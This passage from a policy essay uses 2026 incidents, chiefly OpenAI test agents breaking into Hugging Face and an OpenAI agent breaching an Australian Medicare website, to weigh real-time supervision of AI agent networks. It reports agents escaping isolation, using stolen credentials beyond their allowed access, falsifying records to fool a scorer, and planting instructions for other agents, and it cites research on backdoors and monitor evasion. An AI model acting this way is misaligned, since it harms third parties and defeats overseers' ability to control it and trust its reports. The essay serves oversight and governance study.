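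| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI still does not know | OpenAI could stop the agents; Hugging Face could shut them out once it noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it detected earlier that week | It knows that AI agents were responsible, but not whose | Both, but OpenAI does not know it needs to |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Neither knows that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Both |
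| July 19 | Another alert goes off at OpenAI, which begins to stop the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 20 | The two companies compare what they have found | Both now know that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Both |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, having made the connection almost by accident. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story.

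In 2003, MISO could have learned about the Stuart-Atlanta line with one call to PJM. In 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face got in touch on July 17, but neither knew that it had half of the answer, and they needed another three days and a second alert to put the halves together.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act that did not depend on another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Stopping the run on June 27 would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out why isolated agents were exchanging messages. It would not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on July 8.

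### Membership

A coordinator knows whom it supervises because NERC keeps a registry of companies, and nobody can connect a large power plant to the grid without a line that another company must agree to. The nearest equivalent for agents would be an identifier showing other systems which agent is acting, which model it uses and who runs it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill, so a supervisor could not yet rely on them.

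Hugging Face had nothing of the kind in July. It saw thousands of actions from what it described as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It thought the agents might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention that the actions might come from a test at an AI company.

OpenAI did not have a complete list of its own agents and models, though such a list should be easiest to make when one organization controls them all. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for the same internal service, so the credential did not identify which agent was acting. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on July 29.

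An identifier also helps only if the agent uses it. The agents in July used accounts whose credentials other people had accidentally exposed, so Hugging Face's records would at first have pointed to its own users. Services could refuse agents that don't identify themselves, but an agent with a human user's password may look like that user. Identifiers would therefore work best for ordinary mistakes by agents that follow the rules, where the supervisor mainly needs to know whom to call.

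### Measurements

Each company had detailed records of its own side of the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between July 9 and 13, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It could see what was happening to its servers but not why. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and the written reasoning behind them, but was not looking at them.

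No one had a wide-area view that combined the two in real time. Wijk and colleagues later reconstructed part of one from OpenAI's side. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts, though OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. They rebuilt the message traffic hour by hour, with some small timestamp errors, but did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Their reconstruction shows that the data needed for a wide-area view existed, at least inside OpenAI, but using it took weeks longer than the attack.

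Software can shorten this work. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, then used AI agents to analyse the log in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. A supervisor that depended on commercial models could lose its analysis during an emergency, much as MISO lost its state estimator in 2003.

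The records themselves may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents seemed to be trying to mislead the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to alter the record of their own reasoning, so in this case the reasoning was a better source than the list of actions. This may change, since Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that future models may not share.

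### Limits

Even with perfect measurements, a supervisor needs to know which values are dangerous. Researchers have proposed several signs to look for. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents trade electricity on a smart grid. In one variant, the agents copy one another's trades and make the market volatile. In another, they keep prices high without any explicit agreement. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they suggest what to monitor but not the level at which it becomes dangerous.

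Two such signs would have clearly shown the July attack. More than 50 agents found the message board within hours of the first message and sent over a thousand messages. Then, on July 11, hundreds of agents dropped other projects for the same target. Of the 533 agents active on the board during that phase, over 90% quickly joined the attack, and about 60% of the messages and files concerned it.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, so the natural limit on messages between them was zero. OpenAI's responders knew on June 27 that the agents had exceeded it, but they had no rule requiring them to stop the run within a fixed time. A grid operator has such a deadline for correcting a violation of an IROL.

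Choosing a limit is much harder when agents are supposed to interact. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents, run by different companies, each have a 10% chance of switching to a new supplier in a given hour. On average 100 of them switch. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this number normally varies, is:

σ = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

- n is the number of agents, here 1,000.
- p is each agent's chance of switching, here 0.1.
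- ρ is the average correlation between two agents' decisions. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing.

If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation σ is about 9.5, and a supervisor could set an alarm four standard deviations above the average, at 138 agents. But agents built on the same model and reading the same news will often make the same choice. If the correlation ρ between their choices is only 0.05, σ rises to 68. The alarm at 138 would then often go off in ordinary hours, and keeping the margin of four standard deviations would mean setting it at 371.

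The supervisor would therefore have to know how correlated the agents normally are, and this could change whenever a popular model is updated. Many agents switching at once also isn't necessarily harmful. If the new supplier has cut its prices, 700 agents may have a good reason to switch. On the grid, operators know that 720 MW is too much for line B because it exceeds the line's emergency rating. A website's operators can similarly measure how many requests its servers can handle, and many already limit requests for that reason. No comparable rating exists for how many agents can safely make the same decision across an economy. Both a human supervisor and an automatic circuit breaker would need one.

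Some dangers might not produce a high reading at all. Agents that tacitly keep prices high could make a market look unusually calm.

### Who can stop an agent

Several organisations usually have some control over an agent, and each can stop a different part of what it does.

| Organisation | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All use of a model on its own servers | Copies of open-weight models that others run | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 |
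| Company deploying the agent | Its own agents, and their access to its systems | Other companies' agents | OpenAI began to stop ExploitGym runs on July 19 |
| Cloud host or platform | Accounts and machines on its service | Agents that run or move elsewhere | Agents used an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service, as a base for the attack |
| Target of the agent's actions | Access to its own systems | The agent itself | Hugging Face revoked credentials and rebuilt affected machines |

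July 2026 was an easy case because OpenAI both provided the model and deployed the agents, so it could stop everything itself. If a small company had run the agents with another provider's model, Hugging Face would have had to identify both companies and persuade one of them to act. With an open-weight model on privately owned machines, only the company running the agents could have stopped them directly.

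Cloud hosts can shut down a machine, but they need to know which one. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform. The weakness was in its customer's application, which did not require authentication. OpenAI also found that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, according to Forlini. Each service could have closed an account, but none could see the whole attack.

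None of these companies had a duty to obey another. Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to stop its agents, and OpenAI would probably have agreed, but in the grid's terms the request would have been advice, not an operating instruction.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the intrusion, OpenAI gave its staff something closer to an operating limit. It has expanded the software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

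OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert reached OpenAI's responders on June 27, and the on-call staff saw no need to stop. The bigger improvement is that staff must now justify letting a suspicious run continue. Grid coordinators follow the same default when they disagree about an emergency.

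The events of July 19 allow a rough test of the new rule. The alert went off at 12:03 UTC. Agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43 and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. If the rule had applied and the alert had paged somebody immediately, a pause would have been due by 12:33. That pause could have prevented both the access to the secrets and the takeover of the machine if it had reached every agent involved.

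The attack on Hugging Face's systems also lasted long enough for a rule like this to matter. The agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines. That left human supervisors more time than a cascade on the grid does, although future agents may be faster.

OpenAI is still developing tools to halt every evaluation with a given type of agent or task, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. It also has to define which behaviours require escalation and who makes the decision. The rule applies only inside OpenAI, which wrote it and can change it, whereas a coordinator that misses the 30-minute limit for an IROL has to answer to NERC.

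### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was looking for figures on medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November that show how slowly information about the breach travelled.

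| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gains access and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

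National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, citing the government, gives the start date as July 18, which would shorten the time before OpenAI's email from 83 days to 54. The tabled documents and other press reports give June, and the documents are probably the better source.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. It said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency took almost 36 hours to find the message.

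A direct line between OpenAI and the government could have saved most of the nine days the news took to reach senior officials, and perhaps some of the time OpenAI spent on validation. It could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done and, like FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, had no reason to call anyone.

The harm was small, which may explain why nobody hurried. Officials said the agent had not accessed personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". But Australian officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing. Until then, they had to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the incident was minor.

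### Powers and channels at the end of 2026

Companies have strengthened their internal procedures since July. Governments have responded mostly with investigations.

| Power or channel | Who holds it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a suspicious run after 30 minutes | OpenAI staff | In use, with wider monitoring under way |
| Halting all evaluations of one type | OpenAI staff | In development |
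| Paging a responder within minutes, including at weekends | Hugging Face | In use since July |
| Tracking, investigating and disclosing unauthorised actions by agents | OpenAI | Announced shortly before the Medicare case became public |
| Reporting an intrusion to law enforcement | The affected organisation | Used by Hugging Face |
| Taking a vulnerable service offline | Its owner | Used by the Australian government for the Medicare website |
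| Prosecuting computer intrusion | Police and prosecutors | Existing law, but Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether the incident broke it |
| Requirements specific to AI safety | Australian government | Possible legislation in 2027 |
| Independent investigation of serious agent incidents | Outside researchers | Done at OpenAI after the July attack, and proposed by METR for future incidents |

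No government measure in this table matches the coordinator's power to issue an order while the danger is developing. OpenAI itself decided on the shutdowns it describes in July. Police might seize a computer or obtain a court order, but they first have to know which company is responsible, and in July the company was not identified until a week after the attack had ended.

METR proposes that, after an incident, independent investigators examine which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the behaviour came from particular training runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Such investigations would resemble the inquiries that followed the blackouts of 2003 and 2011.

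### Where the comparison with the grid fails

Power flows on the grid have to add up, so a state estimator can detect a faulty meter. Messages, purchases and database changes do not add up in this way, so if a log omits one message, the rest still look normal. Payments come closest, because whatever one account pays another must receive, so a supervisor of agents' payments could check one record against another. But the July agents harmed Hugging Face by copying data and gaining access, which payment records would not have shown.

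Networks of AI agents are also far more open to new members than the grid is. The grid has small generators outside its registry too, but an unregistered rooftop panel cannot connect itself to a distant substation, whereas an agent can reach any internet service that accepts its requests. One company can also launch thousands more agents within days. A supervisor with authority over the largest AI companies would still have no direct control over agents running on open-weight models elsewhere.

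Agents also adapt to obstacles. When a transmission line fails, its power may shift to the next weakest line, but engineers can simulate a list of such contingencies in advance and expect the same line to behave similarly tomorrow. On July 6, OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of the compromised internal service online with the known weaknesses blocked, but agents were back on the internet less than two days later. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A safety study based on each agent's usual behaviour could miss this, because in July the agents achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues think similar agents would probably not have achieved alone.

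The grid has this problem to some extent, since power traders and plant owners also adapt to rules. But they do so through companies that NERC or FERC can identify, and the physics of the wires doesn't change.

Finally, stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. When a grid operator disconnects customers, the overload falls, and the operator can reconnect them once the danger passes. The July agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face could revoke stolen passwords but could not take back the information in the copied files. On July 19, agents from a different model, in a separate run, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI.

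A mistaken stop can do lasting damage as well. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's records might leave them split between the old system and the new one. A supervisor of agents would often have to decide without knowing whether either choice could be reversed.

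## Whether agent networks need an authority that acts in real time

A supervisor of AI agents would be hard to build, but that doesn't settle whether one is worth building. The case for an authority that watches the agents of many organisations and gives binding orders while a danger develops rests on six premises:

1. Agents run by one organisation can harm others.
2. No participant sees enough to prevent this alone.
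3. There is time to intervene between the first usable warning and the harm.
4. Somebody can define the dangerous states beforehand.
5. Somebody can carry out the authority's orders.
6. Mistaken orders cost less than the harm that justified orders prevent.

The argument depends on all six. The first two also support weaker arrangements, such as a body that collects data from everyone but gives no orders.

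### Harm that crosses a boundary and harm that spreads

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can harm an organisation that has no part in running them. But burglars and polluters also harm strangers, and societies deal with them without an authority that acts in real time. The grid needs coordinators because the failure of one element can overload the next. A critic can fairly ask whether failures among agents spread this way, since the July attack did not set off a chain of failures at other companies.

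Some experiments suggest that they can. Reid and colleagues describe three that bear on the question:

- Researchers put one persuasive, adversarial agent into a group of agents that were debating the answer to a question. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group shifted towards a false answer.
- Piatti and colleagues let language-model agents draw on a shared resource that renews itself, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.
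- Boisvert and colleagues tampered with a small fraction of the examples from which a model learns to act as an agent. This planted a hidden behaviour that survived later training and leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time. Any company that builds agents on such a model inherits the fault.

Of the three tests, only the debate shows a failure passing from one agent to another. In the fishery, the harm comes from many agents each taking a little too much. The tampered model causes its damage before the agents interact. The tests were controlled, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they happen between real companies.

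Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts, but that count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. The closest precedent for a real cascade is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off American share values. The trading programs reacted to the same prices at the same time, as purchasing agents might, though they were not language models. A cascade of agent failures across many companies is therefore plausible, but nobody has documented one.

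### Seeing the whole network

Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organisation sees everything its own agents do but not the pattern they form with other organisations' agents. The events of July 2026 are a weaker example of this gap than they seem, because OpenAI had its own early warnings and a stricter internal rule might have been enough.

The gap matters more when no single company is at fault. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which again were not language models. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no way to communicate. Each station owner saw only rising profits and had no reason to complain. Somebody had to compare prices across stations to notice the pattern.

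But overcharging builds up over months, so nobody needs to stop it within half an hour. A competition authority can collect the data, investigate and impose fines. The premise therefore supports sharing data more than giving orders in real time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, argues that no single actor can obtain the information needed to govern interacting agents. It suggests pooling what companies already report under the Act in the EU's AI Office or another central body. We need a further argument about speed to justify giving such a body the power to issue orders.

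### How much time there is

The three main events in the earlier sections allowed very different amounts of time:

| Event | Earliest clear warning | Time until the main failure or attack | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Loss of the first major line | About an hour | The Northeast separated within about ten seconds |
| Southwest, 2011 | A contingency analysis result that nobody opened | 44 minutes | The first transformers tripped in under 40 seconds |
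| Hugging Face, 2026 | The alert of June 27 | 14 days | Agents needed just under 13 hours to get from one machine to administrative access |

The 44 minutes in 2011 came before anything failed, which is when coordinators do most of their useful work. Live supervision can therefore be useful even though the final cascade was fast.

The days people had to intervene in 2026 are not a safe guide to the future either, because those agents first had to break in. Agents that trade with one another do not need to break in, and each step may take seconds. In *Assured Autonomy*, a paper from operations research (the mathematical study of planning and logistics), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) point out that supply chains evolve over hours to weeks, which allows people to intervene. Vehicles and aircraft need responses within milliseconds to minutes. Whether people have time to intervene therefore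 depends on what the agents do.

When events move too fast for people to respond, a supervisor would have to find dangers beforehand by simulation, as grid operators do with contingency analysis. Reid and colleagues propose joint tests in which several companies' agents interact in a closed environment. Without such tests, each company has to guess how the others' agents work. But the tests are less reliable than grid simulations, and even a good one goes out of date as the agents and their surroundings change.

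### Buying time with delays

Rules can also create time by slowing the agents down. Reid and colleagues list mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, and clearance periods when the owner can still cancel a deal.

Suppose harm requires a chain of k transactions, each of which takes s seconds, and a rule adds a delay of d seconds to each. The whole chain then takes

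T = k × (s + d)

Without a delay, the chain's six two-second transactions take 12 seconds. If operators need ten minutes to respond, the delay must be at least 600 / 6 − 2 = 98 seconds per transaction. The rule would also stretch every harmless six-transaction chain to ten minutes. A company ordering server hardware would hardly notice, but a market where agents buy electricity to balance supply from minute to minute could not work with that delay.

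A delay could apply only to large or irreversible transactions, though agents might then split a large payment into small ones. It would also have to apply to every company in a market, because a company that waits voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't.

Some harms are complete after the first step. A marketplace can hold a payment for two minutes, but once a service has sent out a private file, nobody can retrieve it. Holding every download for inspection would make most online services unusable. Delays also help only if somebody uses the time. OpenAI had two weeks after its first alert, so another 98 seconds would have made no difference.

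### Defining the danger in advance

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), suggests several warning signs: transactions between agents suddenly become more frequent, one group of agents takes an unusual share of a resource, or agents create new tools at an unusual rate. The paper warns that advanced agents would probably learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so it recommends thresholds that change and that participants don't know.

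Secret thresholds are harder to game, but a company that doesn't know a limit can't design its agents to respect it or easily check whether an order was justified. On the grid, a main benefit of operating limits is that utilities can plan around them, which Entergy could not do with MISO's temporary limit in Louisiana. A supervisor could reduce this problem by publishing what agents must not do, such as overload a named service, and keeping secret only the readings that trigger an investigation.

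Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an emergency kill-switch, but agents often operate in situations that nobody foresaw. This objection is strong against automatic switches but weaker against a human supervisor, who can react to unlisted events. But a human needs time to react, so the faster the agents act, the more the supervisor has to know beforehand, and in fast markets both time and that knowledge are scarce.

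Alarms for rare dangers are also often false. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm goes off in 90% of the dangerous hours and 1% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 hours, it goes off in 9 of the 10 dangerous hours and about 100 safe ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

### Who would carry out the order

Several organisations can each stop part of what an agent does, but nobody coordinates these powers. Reid and colleagues write that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared tools and marketplaces. The operators have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business. By contrast, an American utility that disconnects customers on its coordinator's order is meeting a legal duty.

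The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to make human intervention possible, for example with a stop button. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the companies using these systems have no clear duty to set up the oversight measures the provider specifies. The duties for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and many agents will not count as high-risk. A stop button also doesn't automatically stop work that an agent has passed on to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track every delegated task.

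The owners who most need to be stopped may be those who ignore orders, especially if they run open-weight models on their own machines. A supervisor could then order someone else to act, as a grid coordinator does when a power plant refuses. Websites could block the agents and banks could hold their payments, but only if they could recognise the agents. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An owner who can hide behind dozens of identities could keep using the others after one is blocked.

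### The price of a mistaken order

If a justified stop prevents all of the harm, stopping is worthwhile on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × M

Here p is the probability that an alarm is real, H is the harm that would otherwise follow, and M is the cost of a mistaken stop. For the alarm above, p is 9/109, so H has to be more than about 11 times M. Halting agents that might be breaking into a hospital's systems would easily pass this test, but halting thousands of purchasing agents because they all prefer the same supplier probably would not.

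The obvious remedy is to start with a response that causes little disruption. If an alarm only slows transactions for a minute while somebody checks, M is small and many false alarms are tolerable, but a complete halt needs much better evidence.

However, less disruptive measures may not stop a serious attack, and M is hard to estimate when a halt leaves work half finished. Gardhouse and colleagues note that undoing an agent's actions requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist. The supervisor would also stop agents too often if regulators could penalise it only for withholding orders, as under IRO-001-4.

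### Live monitoring with graded circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for live supervision. They imagine a market of agents whose connections to the outside world all run through monitored gateways. When readings cross a threshold, circuit breakers respond in stages:

1. The market raises transaction costs for the fastest agents or limits how many requests they can send.
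2. If that isn't enough, it can pause all non-essential activity.
3. The halt automatically triggers an analysis of the cause.
4. Normal activity resumes once the analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Independent human overseers could intervene too, but agents may interact faster than people can follow, so the paper also proposes letting some automated systems interrupt agents. It recommends procedures for restarting safely if an interruption turns out to be unjustified.

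This would come close to a reliability coordinator with automatic protection built in. But the proposal depends on someone running the market and controlling who enters, and the paper describes a future network rather than today's internet. Reid and colleagues include similar circuit breakers among their controls and see the same limitation. The operator of a shared platform can install them, but agents on the open internet interact without a platform between them. Their report explicitly makes no policy recommendations, so it is better evidence that such controls could be useful than that a government should impose them.

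An automated supervisor that relied on the models it supervised could miss the failures they have in common. Discussing hospitals, Dai and colleagues call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard because a second model often has the same blind spots as the first.

### Supervision after the fact

The opposing view is that agents act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to override them in real time. On this view, governments should instead hold companies liable for the damage their agents do, investigate serious incidents, and punish negligence. Companies know their own agents best, and liability would give them a reason to set sensible limits. This approach would need no central control room and would avoid halting harmless agents by mistake.

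Gardhouse and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the first half of this view. They doubt that people can follow agents working at superhuman speed and scale, and note that close oversight can destroy the economic benefit of having an agent. They criticise the AI Act for naively assuming that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing it is technically feasible.

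They want regulators to monitor continuously how agents behave in practice, rather than supervise only afterwards, and they fault the Act for leaving regulators without suitable tools to intervene. They also describe weaknesses in the rules that apply after an incident. Companies have to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their AI system, but the cause may lie in the interaction of a model, a tool and another company's agent. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate such incidents but have no specific duty to report what they find.

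Investigators also need staff. The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, spread across six units that had many other tasks. METR, which focuses on risks from agents built on the most advanced models, had 30. The AI Office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

A small company may also be unable to pay the penalties for a large accident. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if an overseer finds malice or negligence, and that insurers charge risky agents more. Deposits and insurance would make compensation more reliable, but they can't retrieve stolen data.

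### Automatic limits set in advance

Dai and colleagues would have people design the rules within which agents act, and adjust them when conditions change, rather than approve individual actions. If a reading crosses a fixed threshold, the system automatically restricts what the agents may do. If the problem persists, the system switches to a cautious standard policy. If the risk remains high, the agents need a person's permission before they commit to anything.

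The paper supports this with experiments on the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which players manage successive stages of a supply chain and tend to over-order when deliveries are late. In a 2025 laboratory study, teams of AI agents achieved lower total costs than human teams. Dai and colleagues attribute such results less to the agents' free reasoning than to the rules constraining them, such as budget caps that prevent panic ordering. But the game's supply chain has a known structure, and its agents work towards a common result. Rival companies would first have to agree on who sets the caps.

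The paper presents the power grid as the best example of this approach. But in 2011 an automatic scheme on the grid disconnected badly needed generators, which shows that predictable behaviour does not protect against a wrong setting. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can even spread the consequences faster.

The three approaches overlap. A graded circuit breaker is an automatic limit, and investigators could help set it. The main disagreement is over whether someone should be able to monitor activity across companies and give those companies orders during an event.

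### Three firms and one shared service

Suppose a bank, an insurer and a travel company use agents that check customers' identities with the same online service. The service can answer 1,000 requests a minute and crashes at 4,000. Each firm normally sends 300 a minute. If an agent gets no answer, it repeats the request a minute later and asks a second agent to send it too, so each unanswered request becomes two.

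One day a security warning makes every firm recheck some customers, and each sends 400 requests for one minute. New requests then return to 300 per firm. As long as the service is overloaded,

load in the next minute = 900 + 2 × (load now − 1,000)

A load of 1,100 requests stays constant. A smaller load shrinks, and a larger one grows until the service crashes, even though the surge is over. The service's ordinary limit is 1,000, but 1,100 is closer to an IROL. No firm can calculate either number from its own data. If only one firm had sent 400, the total would have been 1,000 and nothing would have happened.

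| Minute | Nobody intervenes | Duplicates blocked from minute 1 | Duplicates blocked from minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 4,300 (crash) | 900 | 1,700 |

With live monitoring, the supervisor detects 1,200 requests, above the limit of 1,100, and its circuit breaker blocks duplicates. The service catches up by minute 2. If the block comes three minutes later, the service still catches up, but not until minute 12. A person who takes ten minutes to decide would act too late.

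A mandatory delay would help. If agents had to wait ten minutes before trying again, the crash would come after 50 minutes instead of five, which leaves time for a phone call. Spreading the repeated requests randomly over those ten minutes would be better still, because the first 400 would then add only 40 a minute to the normal 900, and the overload would disappear.

**Supervision after the fact.** The service crashes, and the firms miss 108,000 identity checks in the two hours it takes to restore it. Investigators combine the records and find that the load would not have grown if any one firm had sent its usual 300, so each firm can blame the other two.

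Suppose such a crash causes $600,000 in damage every five years and the three firms share the bill equally, so each can expect to pay an average of $40,000 a year. A firm then has good reason to switch off duplicate requests if doing so costs it $20,000 a year in slower service. But if investigators can establish the cause of only one crash in four, the firm's expected bill falls to $10,000 a year and it saves money by changing nothing. Even if the penalties work, they probably won't start preventing crashes until after the first one.

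With **limits set in advance**, the service refuses duplicates from the start, and the surge clears by minute 2 without a supervisor or any exchange of data between the firms. This solution takes the least effort, and the service can adopt it alone.

The limit stops working if the agents can go elsewhere. Suppose they take the 200 unanswered requests to a smaller service that has room for only 50 more. The limit has then protected one service by overloading another, much as a relay does when it disconnects a line and the power shifts to other lines. A supervisor that sees both services could tell the firms to hold back 150 less urgent requests for a minute, after which the two services together would have just enough room for them.

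A fixed limit can also be too strict. If the service allows each firm a third of its capacity, and the insurer needs 600 checks after a storm while the others need 150 each, the service turns away 267 requests although it could answer them all. People can change the limit, but only after somebody notices the problem.

The three firms therefore need a supervisor if their agents can move an overload to other services faster than the people running those services can talk to one another, but not to protect a single service.

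### Objections to a central authority

An authority that could halt many companies' agents would have a great deal of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. A government might also be tempted to use the authority to halt the agents of a critic or a foreign competitor.

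The law could allow the authority only to slow or stop agents, and only for a fixed period unless a court approved an extension. It could also require the authority to publish its orders and bar it from running a market or selling agents. Some utilities are reliability coordinators for regions where they sell power. An AI company in a similar position would be even more tempted to favor itself, because it could stop its rivals' products in an emergency that only it could see.

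The authority would also be a single point of attack. Someone who broke into its systems could stop every agent it supervises or switch off the alarms, and agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services in July 2026. Companies could reduce the risk by verifying each order before carrying it out, and by keeping their own automatic limits active if they lose contact with the authority. But verification takes time, so orders that must be carried out quickly are harder to protect against forgery.

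Companies might monitor their own agents less carefully if they rely on the coordinator to catch problems. The coordinator can also rely on the companies, as in 2003, when MISO left much of its oversight to the utilities. Each side needs its own duties and should be held to them even when the other makes mistakes.

**Commercial secrecy** makes some dangers harder to supervise than others. The supervisor needed only the number of requests and failures each minute to protect the identity service, and nothing about the customers. Reid and colleagues also describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance. But a supervisor would probably have to read agents' messages or written reasoning to recognise an attack like the one in July. Companies will resist sharing those with a body that also supervises their competitors, and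 the collected records would be a target for theft.

National borders may be the hardest problem. Even within the EU, enforcement is split in a complicated way between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models and for systems that the same company builds on them. National authorities supervise most other high-risk systems, and the AI Office needs their help to use coercion on their territory. If an agent combines one company's model with another company's software, both the AI Office and national authorities could be involved before anyone decides who should give the order.

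Reliability coordinators work across the border between the United States and Canada, despite the separate laws on each side, because the countries use largely the same standards and power companies can't move their lines to a more lenient jurisdiction. A company that runs AI agents, however, can move them to servers in another country in minutes.

A national authority would still have some power over foreign agents. Under EU law, authorities can ask online service providers to restrict access to the interfaces people use to reach an AI system. This can protect users and companies at home without another government's consent, but the agent keeps running abroad. To stop it there, the authority would need a foreign counterpart to accept its evidence in time to act, and they would have to agree on that procedure before the emergency.
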